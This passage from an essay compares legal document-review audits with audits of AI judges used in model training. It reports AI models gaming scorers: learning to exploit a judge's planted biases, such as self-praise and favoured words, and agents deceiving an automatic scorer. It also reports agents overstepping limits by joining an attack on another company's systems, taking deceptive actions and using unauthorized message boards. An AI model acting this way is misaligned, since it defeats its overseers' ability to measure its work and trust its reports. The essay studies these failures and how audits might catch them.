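In the example, this gives (8.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 5%. But if the developer thought the false-alarm rate was 3%, the estimate would be 7.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into a more careful estimate, and notes that most existing systems either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or use rough fixes. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human labels a developer needs for a chosen precision. It accepts that AI ratings may replace human ones where the stakes are low and the quantity being measured is well defined, but not in areas such as safety assessment.

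### A model that learns the judge's mistakes

A model in training gets thousands of scored attempts and can learn from them what the grader misses, whereas an email does not change in response to a classifier's score. Employees who expect a lawsuit may write more carefully, but they do not get scored attempts to learn from.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the judge's score as a sum:

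score = true quality + bias + random error

At first, the model can raise its score by writing better answers, but later it may gain more from features that the judge rewards even though they don't improve the answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines over-optimization as the case where the score keeps rising while the quality of the work stops improving and eventually falls.

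To see when this starts, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge. They added a bonus whenever an answer used certain words, followed a particular format, included a blessing or praised itself. They tested each bias on two kinds of task, and the model learned to exploit it in six of the eight cases. On instruction-following tasks, the model started exploiting the favored words after 116 training steps, the format after 301 and self-praise after 478. Models found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers.

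The self-praise bonus did the most damage. A model trained on medical questions without a planted bias improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on a health benchmark, while one trained with the bonus fell to 36.1. On instruction following, the self-praising model scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. But on a general benchmark scored by another AI judge, the self-praising model did slightly better, 10.5 against 8.5. A second AI judge may therefore fail to detect that a model has learned to exploit the first.

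Over-optimization can also happen without a planted bias. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much, to score the models' answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by almost 22 points from its peak.

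They then tried a partial remedy. Each training step left out a random share of the rubric's criteria so that the model could not rely on any one of them. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model they trained.

| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the criteria left out | 31.5% | 30.1% |
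| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria left out | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The remedy slowed the decline but did not stop it. The stronger judge is an imperfect measure of quality, but being too strict by a constant amount would not explain why its score fell while the other judge's rose. The stronger judge could still have become less accurate as the answers changed. Yang, Guo and colleagues think this is less likely, because the model's later answers had become more uniform and followed templates.

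A better training judge helps more. Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were unanimously rejected by the stronger panel. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. So over-optimization depends on the quality of the judge and the length of training, and a developer who notices it can stop early. Updating the judge with new human feedback also slows over-optimization, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, each round helps less than the one before.

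These experiments used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns against fitting a single law to studies that used different tasks and measures. But something similar can happen without any training. The same paper cites an experiment from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* in which a system that exploited its judge passed all 47 contract-analysis cases, while a clean baseline passed 68.1%.

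Agents with access to tools can also search for the scoring method. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that this was the most common reason agents gave for joining an attack on another company's systems. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to do so. A judge that sees mostly the finished work would have difficulty noticing such behavior.

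Litigants can manipulate a measure too. A producing party can raise its recall by lowering the cut-off, and can choose an expert who reads the request narrowly. But someone has to choose to do these things, and a blind sample of the finished production may expose them. A model can learn to exploit the judge that scores it without anyone intending it, and more training can strengthen the behavior.

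### A collection that stays the same

Lawyers can test a production after they have selected it, but a model in training changes at every step, and the judge's error rate can change with it. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of the stronger panel on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly gave credit on 10%. A developer who checked only then would have missed the growing share of wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues measured later.

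*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a developer correcting a judge's estimates with labels from earlier runs. With 600 old labels, the corrected estimates were off by 19 percentage points on average, and even with 4,800 they were off by 8. Labeling a random 12% of the new runs reduced the error to 2 points. The simulation does not show which approach needs fewer labels in total, but it is a good reason to draw part of every audit from current work.

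Auditing ten versions of a model at 2,480 hours each would take 24,800 hours. *EuroExec* points out that an organization eventually loses access to the experts who took part, and adding newer models then means repeating the whole study. Repeated audits can also mislead, because a developer who audits one version after another and releases the first that passes will sometimes release one that passed by chance. Lewis and colleagues found this bias in common rules for stopping a document review.

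A developer can narrow this difference by freezing a model before releasing it. Auditing the frozen model on a fixed set of tasks is much like auditing a finished document production. The audit can show that training went wrong, but it cannot undo the training. Its results also apply only to tasks like those in the sample, and customers keep bringing new kinds of work, whereas a collection of old emails does not change after the audit.

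### What a coverage audit can carry over

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari have adapted the legal methods to machine learning, and they name technology-assisted review among the closest precedents for their work. They consider any system that selects items from a large collection and discards the rest. In their example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for people to label.

An auditor checks 300 random excluded sentences and finds none relevant. With 97.5% confidence, the filter has missed at most 853 relevant sentences. The limit would be 1,287 if the auditor had found one and 1,668 if the auditor had found two. The auditor also checks 500 selected sentences and finds 100 relevant. Together, the two samples show with 95% confidence that the filter's recall is at least 85%.

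These limits are exact for samples of any size, unlike the approximations that many lawyers use. The same methods let an auditor check more items where misses seem likely and still get a valid limit.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply the method to building sets of labeled data and to finding passages that a language model needs to answer a question. They do not apply it to AI judges, but a developer could treat the runs that a judge passes as the excluded items, and those with serious defects as the relevant ones. Checking 300 passed runs at two hours each would take 600 hours. If none had a serious defect, the developer could be 97.5% confident that at most 1.2% of all passed runs did. In the earlier example, where the true rate was 1.1%, the sample would more likely contain about three defects, and the limit would be about 2.9%. Estimating this limit takes much less work than estimating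 the judge's recall, and the limit may be more useful for a finished model.

But the guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the auditor finalizes the selection system before looking at the audit labels. Anyone who uses the audit results to improve the system needs new labels to certify the improved version. A developer can meet this condition by freezing the model and judge. During training, the developer would have to audit each new version separately or plan a valid series of audits in advance.

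The other assumption is that every label is a correct yes or no. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to relax it for the number of misses. If the auditor is sure to recognize at least half the relevant items, the limit on that number doubles. That share is hard to know because it depends on whose decisions count as correct, as it did for the two teams at Verizon.

Long work is harder to judge, because a report can be mostly accurate but badly organized and wrong on one important point. Cameron argues that statistical validation carries over to yes-or-no classification but not to interpretation. Rubrics turn a long task into many yes-or-no questions, so an auditor can count errors. However, Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that answers can meet more of the criteria while getting worse overall.

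Labeling documents as responsive or not also hides how much they differ in importance. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol gives the requesting party the responsive documents that the review missed, so that party can assess their importance itself. A developer could similarly publish or share the defects its judge missed, so that others could see how serious they were.

### Who demands the proof

Litigants tested their software partly because opponents demanded it and judges could order it. Rule 26(g) also required a lawyer to sign the discovery response. In Cameron's view, lawyers cannot meet that duty by relying on a number the tool produces about its own work.

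AI developers have no direct equivalent of the requesting party. Customers see the work they receive, but usually not the judge's scores or the experts' corrections. A regulator may demand information, but it does not normally contest training decisions the way an opposing party contests a review protocol. An executive may approve a model's release without certifying to anyone outside the company that the judge was accurate enough to train it.

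A developer may need an opponent less than a litigant does. A producing party can benefit from missing a damaging email, while a developer usually wants its model to work well and loses customers if it doesn't. This gives developers a reason to pay for audits that nobody requires. That reason is weaker when customers cannot easily see the defects, or when an audit would delay a release or lower a score that the company wants to advertise. A developer in that position might prefer not to know the result, as the judge in *Mallinckrodt* said of litigants.

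Outside evaluators are the closest equivalent to the opposing party. After the attack that Greenblatt describes, METR and the research group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents. They took no payment from OpenAI and published their findings, which included agents' attempts to deceive the automatic scorer. Access that a company grants voluntarily can therefore produce evidence that embarrasses it.

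But the agreement with OpenAI also limited what they could examine to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, leaving out whether the company's safeguards had worked. Nearly all the transcripts came from a single week in July. OpenAI later reported that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, but that use was out of scope. In a lawsuit, a requesting party that received one week of email could ask a judge for the rest.

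A party with the right to ask for error estimates may still not get them, as the LinkedIn plaintiffs found after agreeing to an order that did not require their disclosure. An outside evaluator who accepts a developer's terms is in a similar position but has no judge to go back to if evidence of a problem emerges later.
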